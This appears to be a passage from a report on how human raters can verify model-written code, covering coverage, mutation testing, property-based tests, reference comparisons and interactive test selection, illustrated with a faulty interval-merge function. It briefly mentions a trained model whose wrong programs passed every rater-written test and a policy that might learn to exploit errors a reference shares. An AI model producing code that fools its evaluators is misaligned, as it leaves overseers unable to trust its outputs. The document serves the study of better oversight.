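A coverage report is most useful for showing which lines the tests never ran. Suppose a merge program returns None for an empty list when it should return an empty list. If the generator always makes at least one interval, the faulty line never runs. The report marks that line as unexecuted, so the rater can see that the tests need an empty list. But the report can't show code that is missing from the program, such as the call to max that the faulty merge function lacks.

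High coverage is much weaker evidence. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random test suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the developers' own tests. They evaluated the suites with mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a changed copy, or mutant, if at least one of its tests fails on it.

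When the researchers ignored suite size, coverage was closely related to the share of mutants detected. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites tend to cover more code and detect more mutants. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. It was nearly zero for the date library Joda Time, but between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one that requires every combination of conditions, were hardly more informative than counting executed statements.

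Some earlier studies found that coverage predicts fault detection only when it is very high, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that their suites rarely reached that level. A rater testing a 20-line function can easily reach 100% coverage, so their result does not directly apply there.

Other researchers questioned how to read the result. Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, argue that practitioners usually have to judge a single suite and seldom compare many suites for one program. Across suites from many open-source projects, they found that statement coverage predicted mutant detection best. A mutation-testing researcher replied in *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015) that the main result of Inozemtseva and Holmes's paper is the strong overall relation between coverage and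 mutant detection.

The disagreement is largely about whether to hold the number of tests constant. A rater with a generator has little reason to do so, since running another thousand inputs takes almost no extra effort. If coverage rises from 40% to 90% as the run grows, the run has become more useful, regardless of how much of the improvement comes from its size. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can't rise further, even though more inputs may still expose bugs.

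Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose estimating the probability that a test set detects a particular fault, given that it meets a goal such as full coverage. In tests of the merge function on random pairs of intervals, the first overlapping pair completes branch coverage. Overlapping pairs are equally likely to be staggered or nested, and only one of these kinds triggers the bug, so a run that stops at full coverage has a 50% chance of having triggered it. Ten more random pairs raise that chance to 99% without changing the coverage report.

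Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the share of mutants detected may be a better measure of a test suite than coverage. This measure would also expose the weakness of crash-only fuzzing, because a test detects a mutant only if it runs the changed line and then fails. If a tool changed the "<=" in the merge function to ">", a fuzzer generating random intervals would run the changed line thousands of times. The function would return many wrong lists without crashing, so the fuzzer would not detect the mutant.

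## How does property-based testing catch wrong answers?

Property-based testing can use the same generators as fuzzing, but it also checks each output against a rule, so it can catch wrong lists that fuzzing misses when it checks only for crashes. Whether it finds the bug in the merge function depends on the rule, and some sensible rules for merging intervals miss it.

The claim under test is again ∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)). This means that for every input x that meets the precondition, the property P holds of x and the program's output f(x). Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* that P often consists of several rules joined by "and". One valid input whose output breaks any of these rules refutes the claim.

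### A run in Hypothesis

In Hypothesis, the Python library, a test of the merge function takes a few lines:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

interval = st.lists(st.integers(1, 100), min_size=2, max_size=2,
                    unique=True).map(sorted)

@given(st.lists(interval))
def test_merge(xs):
    out = merge([list(x) for x in xs])    # the program gets a copy
    for start, end in xs:
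        assert any(a <= start and end <= b for a, b in out)
```

Hypothesis calls a generator a strategy. The strategy `interval` draws two different whole numbers from 1 to 100 and sorts them, so every interval meets the precondition. `st.lists(interval)` builds lists of these intervals, including the empty list, and the `@given` line makes Hypothesis run the test function on those lists. The assertion in the last line checks the property that every input interval lies inside some output interval.

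Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default. About a third of random pairs of intervals are nested, so at least one of the 100 lists will almost certainly fail. The failing list might be [12,87],[15,31],[40,96],[52,60], for which the function returns [12,31],[40,60].

Hypothesis then shrinks this list. It tries simpler versions, such as one with an interval removed or a number reduced, and keeps a version only if the test still fails. The smallest failing list that this strategy can produce is [1,3],[1,2], for which the function returns [1,2]. Shrinking does not always reach the smallest case, but it usually comes close.

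Shrinking helps a rater who has ten minutes per program. To check the original list, the rater has to merge four intervals by hand and compare the results. With the shrunk list, the rater sees at once that the output stops at 2 although an input interval runs to 3. The small case also hints at the cause, because it contains only an interval followed by a shorter one.

Sometimes a shrunk counterexample points to a particular line of code. De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026), in *Property-based testing in Python*, planted a bug in an addition function so that it subtracts when x is greater than 10,000. Their test asserted that add(x, y) equals add(y, x), and Hypothesis reported x = 10001 and y = 1. That x is the smallest that triggers the bug, and y = 0 would hide it because adding and subtracting zero give the same result. A rater who sees 10001 can look for a condition containing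 10,000.

### Weak and strong properties

Suppose the rater had instead tested that the output intervals are in order and do not overlap. The faulty function would always pass, even when it loses part of an interval, because it starts a new block only if the next interval begins after the current block ends. It would also pass a test that merging the output a second time changes nothing, since an output without overlaps leaves nothing to merge. Both tests miss the error because they don't compare the output with the input.

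The containment rule in the test above compares the output with the input, and it fails on nested intervals. But a function that returns one interval from the smallest start to the largest end would pass it. For [1,2],[8,10], that function wrongly returns [1,10], which contains both inputs. To catch this error, the rater needs another rule that the output covers only points that the input covers. [1,10] breaks that rule because it covers 5, which is in neither input interval.

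A function that sorts its input but merges nothing satisfies both of these rules. The rule about order and overlaps catches it, although that rule did not catch the original bug.

| Property | Faulty merge | One interval spanning everything | Sorted but not merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in order and without overlaps | passes | passes | fails |
| Merging twice changes nothing | passes | passes | passes |
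| Every input interval lies inside an output interval | fails | passes | passes |
| Output covers no extra points | passes | fails | passes |

Together, the rules on overlaps, containment and extra points reject every answer that the task text rules out. Two overlapping input intervals must lie inside the same output interval, because each must lie inside some output interval and output intervals may not overlap. Assuming that all intervals have a positive length, the rules leave open only whether to join touching intervals. The test can therefore check whether an answer is right without merging any intervals itself.

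Small coding decisions can make a good rule miss wrong answers. If the check for extra points looks only at whole numbers, a program that wrongly joins [1,2] and [3,4] will pass, because no whole number lies between 2 and 3. The check has to include half steps such as 2.5.

The copy in the test code matters for a similar reason. Some Python solutions put the original interval objects into their result and then change the ends. Without the copy, a faulty solution of this type, given [1,10],[2,3], would shorten the test's own [1,10] to [1,3]. The test would then look for [1,3] in the output, find it, and pass.

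Testers can measure how strong a property is by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the test fails. Vikram and colleagues did this for tests that language models had written for 40 Python library functions, using variants of each function that violated a documented property. A rater can do a quick version by making the merge function return an empty list. Of the four rules in the table, only the containment rule fails on this program. The other three pass despite the missing intervals, although two of them fail on other mistakes.

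### What Python projects check

De Oliveira and colleagues found 7,612 property-based tests in 244 Python projects, including PyTorch and NumPy. Two of the researchers independently sorted a random sample of 367 tests into nine categories. The largest category, 30% of the sample, was differential testing, which compares the output with that of a trusted implementation. Developers of established software often have such an implementation, but a rater may not.

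Several other categories need only the program itself. An invariant is something a transformation must preserve, such as the length of a list after sorting. A bound limits the output, such as a rule that a price is never negative. A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse. For example, a test can encode a text, decode it and check that the result matches the original. A round trip can't test the merge function, because many different inputs produce the same merged output and merging therefore has no inverse.

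Some results are hard to compute but easy to verify. For example, a tokeniser splits a text into pieces, and a test can join the pieces and compare the result with the original text. The rules for merged intervals are similar, since checking that one interval lies inside another is easier than merging. Another category of test checks that invalid inputs raise the expected exception. A further category checks that random inputs cause no crash, which is fuzzing written as a property.

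A test can also compare the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. Naziri and colleagues call this a metamorphic oracle. It helps when nobody knows the right answer for either input. For example, reversing the list of intervals should not change the merged result.

The faulty function nearly always passes that test because it sorts the intervals first. It fails only if two intervals have the same start and different ends, because sorting then leaves them in the order given. With endpoints drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, that happens in about 1.3% of random pairs. A better relation is that adding an interval inside an existing one should not change the output. Adding [2,3] to [1,10] changes the faulty function's output from [1,10] to [1,3].

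Property-based tests often target code about as small as the functions in programming exercises. In April 2026, the Hypothesis developers released a collection of 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories. According to their article about it, a full run of one test executes around 30 lines of the user's code on average, though the number varies widely.

### How many faults these tests detect

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis. They defined 12 kinds of property-based test and wrote a tool that recognises each kind from the code. They then used mutation testing, which checks whether tests detect small deliberate changes to a program (mutations), on the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test.

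This is a large advantage, but it is measured per test, and a property-based test runs 100 inputs by default while a unit test usually runs one. The comparison also used tests that developers had already written, and they may have chosen property-based tests for the parts of a project with the most complicated logic. A rater cannot infer from the factor of 50 how many bugs each method would find in ten minutes, because a unit test for the merge function takes only one line to write.

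Tests that look for exceptions, check whether something is in a collection, or check types were over 19 times more effective than other kinds. A small change to a working program often makes it crash or return a value of the wrong type, which may explain part of this result. The faulty merge function does neither, so tests for exceptions and types would both pass. The containment rule is most like the second of these kinds, which checks whether something is in a collection.

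Wrong programs that reach a rater may be more like the merge function than like a random mutation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained model's wrong programs typically passed every test the rater wrote. A rater who used the kinds of check this ranking lists as most effective could therefore still miss such programs.

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. Of the mutations that the tests detected, they detected 76% within the first 20 inputs. The remaining 24% presumably fail only on less common inputs. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 20 inputs have only an 18% chance of revealing it. A short function runs in a fraction of a second, so a rater has no reason to stop at 20.

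### How false alarms arise

A property-based test can also fail on a correct program. According to Naziri and colleagues, this usually happens because the input is invalid or the test checks a property that the program was never required to satisfy.

The interval [5,2] is an invalid input because it ends before it starts. Even a correct merge function may return it unchanged, which would fail a test that every output interval is well formed. Vikram and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a test that GPT-4 wrote for Python's timedelta, a type that represents a length of time. The generator could draw any non-negative number of days, hours and so on, but timedelta raises an error if the total is too large. The test could therefore fail before checking any property.

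A tester can discard invalid inputs. *Tyche*, by Goldstein, Tao and colleagues, gives an example with red-black trees, which are search trees that stay balanced. The test generates a tree, a key and a value, and uses the Hypothesis function `assume` to discard any tree that breaks the red-black rules. It then inserts the key and value into the tree and asserts that looking up the key returns that value.

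Discarding can waste nearly the whole run. If a generator draws both endpoints of an interval uniformly from 1 to 100, the start comes before the end about half the time. In a list of six intervals, all six meet that condition only about 1.5% of the time. The strategy in the test above sorts each pair, so it has nothing to discard.

A precondition can also be too narrow. Vikram and colleagues show a test of Python's sorting function whose generator always produces at least one element, so the test never tries an empty list. Agentic-PBT, a language-model tool that Naziri and colleagues evaluated, is prompted to miss valid inputs rather than generate invalid ones. This is reasonable for a tool that reports bugs to busy maintainers, but a rater may prefer the opposite, at least when inputs are simple. The rater can check the counterexample that comes with a false alarm, but gets no warning when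 the generator misses a valid input.

The other cause of false alarms is a property that requires more than the task does. For example, if a rater requires a gap between neighbouring output intervals, a program that leaves [1,2],[2,3] as they are would fail, even though the task text permits that answer.

The library function numpy.cumsum returns the running totals of a list. According to its documentation, the last total may differ from the result of NumPy's sum function for floating-point numbers, because sum may add the numbers in another order and so round differently. A test of the seemingly obvious property that the two are exactly equal could therefore fail even though numpy.cumsum behaves as documented.

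A rater therefore has to check that the task allows the input and also that the task text rules out the program's output. Shrinking makes both checks easier.

### Judging someone else's property

Language models can propose properties, and older tools can infer them from a program's behaviour, so raters don't have to write their own. But raters still have to decide whether a proposed property is correct, and people often get this wrong.

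*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies with 30 students in total, 11 of them graduates. Each student judged 84 to 127 invariants for one of three Java classes: a stack, a matrix and a polynomial. The tool Daikon produced the invariants by observing each class on 1,000 random test inputs and recording what was always true. Between 65% and 83% of the invariants were correct. The researchers established this by running 100,000 more random tests and another random test program for 24 hours, after which three of them examined every surviving invariant.

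The students worked on paper and had roughly 25 to 40 seconds per invariant. Depending on the class and the study, they misjudged on average 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. Only three to seven students judged each class in each study, so the averages are imprecise, but incorrect invariants were harder to judge in every case. Neither grades nor years of programming experience predicted who would do well.

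Rare cases caused many of the most common mistakes. For example, Daikon inferred that the stack's top method returns null, Java's empty value, exactly when the stack is empty. This invariant looks right but is wrong, because the method also returns null when a user has put null on top of the stack.

A person who keeps an incorrect invariant will get false alarms later, and one who discards a correct invariant loses a check that might have found a bug. Raters also face a harder task than these students, who could assume that the code was correct. A tool that observes a faulty program will describe the fault as normal behaviour. In the faulty merge function's output, the last block always ends where the interval with the latest start ends. Daikon-style inference could propose this as an invariant, even though a correct merge function would violate it.

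Kaufman and Murali give an example of an assertion with two defects. The function under test returns True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion checks that, if the function returns True, the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the threshold. It is too weak, because a function that always returns False would pass. It also raises a false alarm on the list [2,2], where True is the right answer but the two numbers are equal. Only 17.6% of the participants who saw an incorrect assertion for this function recognised that it was incorrect.

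Participants who saw a plain-English comment describing the assertion were no more accurate overall than those who saw none. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without a comment, though the researchers treat this difference as anecdotal. Participants were still significantly more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment.

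People also have limited ability to judge how strong a correct property is. Kaufman and Murali asked participants to rate how completely each assertion described the function, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs the assertion could detect. When a program passes a property that seems thorough, a rater can therefore check the property better by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the property fails than by relying on their impression.

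## When does comparison with a reference program help?

A rater who has a second program for the same task doesn't need to find a property or judge how strong it is. Differential testing works best when this reference implementation is simple and solves the task in a different way. If a language model wrote the reference, both programs may contain the same error and give the same wrong answer.

### A slow reference for the merge function

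When the two programs' outputs differ, the tool shrinks the input and shows the rater the smaller input with both outputs. The rater then works out the correct output from the task text, because the fault may lie in the program under test, the reference or both. The next section reports how well people judge such inputs.

For the merge function, the rater can write a reference that is slow but easy to check:

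```python
def slow_merge(intervals, size=10):
    covered = [False] * size
    for start, end in intervals:
        for cell in range(start, end):    # cell 1 runs from 1 to 2
            covered[cell] = True
    merged = []
    for cell in range(1, size):
        if covered[cell] and covered[cell - 1]:
            merged[-1][1] = cell + 1
        elif covered[cell]:
            merged.append([cell, cell + 1])
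    return merged
```

The function marks every cell that an interval covers, then turns each unbroken run of marked cells into one output interval. It accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10.

In the earlier Hypothesis test, the rater lowers the largest endpoint to 10 and replaces the containment check with `assert out == slow_merge(xs)`. For [1,10],[2,3], the reference marks cells 1 to 9, and marking cell 2 again changes nothing. The reference therefore returns [1,10], while the faulty function returns [1,3]. The outputs differ for about 27% of random pairs of intervals in this range, so 100 random lists will almost certainly expose the bug.

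The same comparison catches both the function that returns one interval spanning everything and the function that merges nothing, whereas property-based testing needed a separate property for each. The reference is unlikely to repeat the program's mistake because it neither sorts the intervals nor compares their ends.

However, the test covers only a narrow range of inputs. An interval from 1 to a billion would need a billion cells, so the test uses only small numbers, and the cells don't work for fractions. A program that goes wrong only on large numbers or fractions will pass.

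A simple reference can also be wrong. If the rater had marked whole-number points instead of cells, the reference would have joined [1,2] and [3,4], and its output would have differed from a correct program's. The rater would notice the mistake by working through the example by hand instead of trusting the reference.

### When neither program is wrong

Suppose another model answer takes the larger end correctly but uses "<" instead of "<=". It keeps [1,2] and [2,3] apart, while the slow reference joins them. The task text doesn't say whether to join touching intervals, so this difference is a false alarm. Such a false alarm can also hide a real bug. If the program used "<" and lacked the call to max, the tool might stop at a touching pair and never show the rater a nested pair.

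The remedy is to normalise the outputs by converting them to a common form before comparing them. Here the rater can join neighbouring intervals in each output wherever one ends exactly where the next begins. The conversion must do no more than that. If it also merged overlapping intervals, it would correct the output of a program that merges nothing, and that program would pass.

For some tasks, the outputs can't easily be converted to a common form for comparison. For example, two programs that look for the shortest route through a network may return different routes of equal length. The rater can then compare the lengths and check separately that each route exists, which adds a property test to the comparison.

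Numbers with decimals cause similar trouble. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 programs written for one specification. In an earlier experiment with the same task, correct programs had seemed to fail because they did their arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer a function that compares numbers with limited precision. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they gave different results in borderline cases.

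Invalid inputs such as [5,2] also produce meaningless differences. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked a language model directly for test inputs, 40.1% were invalid (*LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*). They had the model write an input generator instead, because the model could then turn the task's limits into code one at a time.

### Where a reference can come from

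A trusted solution is the best reference, if one exists. Knight and Leveson compared their 27 programs with a "gold program" that had already been through several million tests and a detailed review. A rater with a new request will rarely have anything comparable.

If the request is to change existing software, the rater can use the earlier version as the reference. This suits changes that should preserve behaviour, such as making a function faster. If the request is to fix a bug, some outputs have to differ, and the rater must separate the intended differences from the accidental ones. Comparison won't reveal a bug that both versions share.

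Other model-written answers are the easiest reference programs to get. Raters who compare two answers to the same request, as in the NVIDIA collection described earlier, already have two programs. If the task allows only one correct output for each input, an input on which the programs differ is a direct reason to prefer one of them. But two programs from the same model, or even from different models, may make the same mistake.

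### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program for the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. The usual reliability estimates assume that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time.

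Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and the shared failures that the researchers examined involved programs from both universities.

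One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

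Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with language models in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

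Of these 48 programs, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle.

Using different languages and agents did not prevent the fault. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. A rater who asked another company's model for a reference program in another language could still get one with the same circle fault.

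Majority voting nevertheless helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, so outvoting it produced much of the gain.

A single specification can't show how common shared errors are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied 224 contest-style problems with twelve models and five languages, keeping only programs that had passed three basic tests. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share about 1.2 failures.

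For the average problem, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than the formula predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the figure was 71.8%. The formula assumes that all tests are equally difficult, so hard tests explain part of the excess. These shared failures still matter to a rater, who needs a reference for the hard inputs on which both programs fail.

The choice of model mattered most. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would be expected if the programs failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. A rater who needs a model-written reference is therefore better off asking a different model than rephrasing the request.

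It is unclear whether better models share fewer errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice, and more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

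The programming results are closer to a rater's task, but they count every input on which both programs fail, even if the two wrong outputs differ. A comparison would report differing outputs and miss only identical ones, so the number of shared failures is an upper limit on the number of errors it misses in this way.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

If a task allows only one output for each valid input, a disagreement between two programs on such an input proves that at least one is wrong, no matter who wrote them or how similar they are. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the programs may both be right or may both make the same mistake.

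How much agreement with a reference program tells a rater depends heavily on how often the two programs share mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's programs are wrong and that the reference agrees with a correct program 90% of the time. If the reference also reproduces a wrong program's outputs a third of the time, agreement lowers the chance that the program is wrong from 30% to about 14%. If it does so only one time in thirty, the chance falls below 2%. Running more inputs doesn't help with an error that both programs share. A policy trained with such a reference might learn to favour those errors, a risk discussed in a later section.

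Knight and Leveson noted that advocates of writing two versions of a program had proposed treating every matching output as correct, which would remove the need to check the outputs by hand. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have detected errors common to both versions.

### Testing without a trusted reference

Valentin and colleagues used disagreement between programs to measure how reliable a model is on a task. They define the model's incoherence as the probability that two programs sampled independently from it give different outputs for a random input, and its error as the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output. When two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their error probabilities. Incoherence is therefore at most twice the error, so if incoherence is 20%, the error is at least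 10%.

The limit works in only one direction. A model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero, whatever its error.

The researchers tested 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Among tasks on which a model made errors, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP (compared with 30% over all tasks) and 5% on HumanEval (compared with 11%).

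Extra programs helped more than extra inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of tasks with errors that were detected rose from 40% with two programs per task to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 improved detection only from 68% to 74%.

Valentin and colleagues say that the method never raises a false alarm, but their proof assumes one correct output per input. Two correct merge functions that treat touching intervals differently would have positive incoherence. Incoherence also describes the model's performance on a task rather than the program being rated. If nine programs agree and one differs, the rater still has to find out which are wrong.

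*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiffCodeGen, a tool that selects a program by majority. It has a model write 18 programs for a task, fuzzes one of them to collect inputs, and runs all 18 on these inputs. After normalising details such as line endings and trailing spaces, it measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which they differ. It then sorts the programs into two groups by distance and picks the most central program of the larger group.

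On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, this raised the share of solved problems by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, the set of problems and how the programs were generated. GPT-4o mini improved from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, which had less room to improve, went from 88.5% to 91.2% on the same problems.

These gains show that the larger group is right more often than a single answer, but it can still be wrong in a given case. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, point out that an earlier consensus method fails when the wrong group is larger. Their system gives extra weight to the one to three worked examples in the task text, whose answers can be trusted. For a rater, the groups are most useful as a source of inputs to check. If most of a model's programs mishandle nested intervals, the one that handles them correctly will be in the minority.

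*Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model two programs and an input for which their outputs match, then prompts it for an input for which they differ. It runs both programs on each suggestion and returns the results to the model, for up to ten rounds. Mokav found such an input for 81.7% of 1,535 pairs of contest programs known to differ, compared with 4.9% for Pynguin, a conventional test generator. In one pair, both programs printed "TRIANGLE" for the example input, and Mokav found another input for which one of them misspelled "SEGMENT".

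AID, the tool by Liu and colleagues, starts from a program that has passed all its existing tests, like many of the programs that misled raters in the study by Wen and colleagues. A language model writes repaired versions of the program, and AID keeps those that also pass the tests. Because these versions often retain the original defect, AID reports a possible bug if even one of them gives a different output, rather than following the majority. With two repaired versions, between 70% and 85% of the reported tests revealed a real defect and gave the correct expected output, depending on the set of programs.

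## Do people judge code better with generated tests?

When two programs give different outputs for the same input, someone still has to decide which output is right. In one small study, programmers who judged two tests before choosing among candidate programs found the correct program about twice as often as programmers who saw only the programs. Larger experiments with automatically generated unit tests found no comparable benefit, probably because testers had to spot wrong expected outputs among many passing tests.

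### Judging tests before programs

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft and two universities. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request and several tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time, and the user says whether a correct program should pass it. The tool discards every candidate that contradicts the answer.

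Fifteen programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and doctoral students, tried this on three short Python tasks, with up to 15 minutes for each. Each task came with four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants had to decide which program, if any, was correct. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

Each participant worked once in each of three conditions. In the control condition, they saw all five programs at once. In the pass/fail condition, they first judged two generated tests. In the output condition, they saw only the inputs of those tests and supplied the expected outputs. Correct answers about the tests removed one or two faulty programs.

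| | Programs only | Judge tests as pass or fail | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mean time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly less mental load in both test conditions. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance, though judging the tests evidently didn't slow people down much.

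With 15 judgments per condition, the accuracy figures correspond to roughly 6, 13 and 10 correct answers. Part of the gain may also come from choosing among fewer programs, since a guess among three is right more often than a guess among five. The errors in the control condition are the most relevant to a rater. In at least five of them, a participant approved a faulty program. Two of these participants had written their own tests, but none of the tests exposed the bug.

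People also made mistakes about the tests. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that output accepted it. Half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted the test if the model had written 3. One such mistake makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

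### Which test to show

To save the user's time, TiCoder first shows the test that splits the candidates most evenly. It runs every test on every candidate and computes a score for each test t:

s(t) = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

If no candidate passes, or none fails, the score is 0. Suppose there are five candidate merge functions, and the test's expected output for [1,10],[2,3] is [1,10]. If two candidates pass and three fail, the score is 2/3, and the user's answer will remove at least two programs either way. A test that all five pass scores 0 because approving it would remove nothing. If every test splits the remaining candidates evenly, three answers reduce eight candidates to one.

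The score has the same weakness as comparing model-written programs with one another. If all five candidates mishandle nested intervals, they all fail the test above. That test then also scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, where the user would probably never see it, even though it is the one test that shows every candidate is wrong.

Besides pass and fail, TiCoder accepts "undefined" as an answer when a test's input violates the precondition, as in a test that the square root of -4 is -2. For the merge function, the interval [5,2] would be such an input. TiCoder discards no programs after an "undefined" answer. If the user had to choose between pass and fail, either answer could make TiCoder discard a correct program over behaviour that the task never specified.

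The user still has to answer a question about such a test. One test used an empty list, which made even the reference solution divide by zero and crash. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so this test scored 8/11, the highest for that task. A rater would need a similar answer for valid inputs whose result the task doesn't specify, such as the touching intervals [1,2],[2,3].

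Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder without people, using a reference solution to answer every question. For GPT-4-turbo on the MBPP tasks, the share of tasks whose top-ranked program was correct rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one pass/fail answer, and to 83.1% after five. The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five answers, but the gains in its table average 33.5 points, even when the answers supply the correct outputs. These simulations measure how well the tests separate programs when the user never makes a mistake, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound.

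### Choosing between outputs

In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had people help choose among SQL database queries they could not read. The queries were meant to answer English questions from Spider, a collection in which database experts had written a query for each question.

For one question, the query should return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. The error is hard to notice in the code. But if the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat, the query returns "Alice", which is clearly wrong because neither student has both pets.

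The researchers' system, APEL, looks for small databases of this kind. OpenAI's Codex model proposes the queries, and APEL keeps up to 16 that behave differently, each with a probability based on how often Codex produced it. APEL then chooses the database for which it expects the person's answer to reduce its uncertainty most:

expected gain = H(before) - average H(after)

H is the entropy of the probabilities. It is zero when one query is certain and largest when all are equally likely. This extends TiCoder's even split to more than two outputs and to candidates with unequal probabilities.

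APEL finds the database by fuzzing, followed by a form of shrinking. It generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one and repeatedly drops 5% of its records, trying to preserve the expected gain. The databases people saw averaged about 8 records. Spider's sample databases averaged more than 33,000 in the researchers' simulations, far too many to check by eye.

A wrong answer does less damage in APEL than in TiCoder because APEL lowers a query's probability without discarding it. APEL initially modeled people as knowing the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise picking an option at random. With three options, they would choose the right one 80% of the time and each wrong one 10%. Suppose the correct query starts at 40% and a faulty one at 60%. One right answer raises the correct query to about 84%, and a wrong answer to the next question brings it back to 40%,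 but later answers can still raise its probability again.

Eleven university students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree answered questions about 240 Spider items. On average, 2.5 students saw each item, and they chose the right output 72% of the time. Combining their answers gave the correct query for 75% of the items, the same as the experts' original queries and more than Codex's first choice (59%). The students did better than the experts on the items Spider classes as hard (73% against 63%) and worse on the easy ones (83% against 93%).

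This comparison favours the students in two ways. APEL used their answers to pick from a list that contained a correct query for 88% of the items, while the experts had written their queries from scratch. Two of the researchers also used APEL to establish the correct answers, which led them to replace 61 of the experts' 240 queries. Spider's corresponding author agreed with the corrections, many of which concerned rare cases. For example, a query for the youngest person returned only one name when two people tied for youngest.

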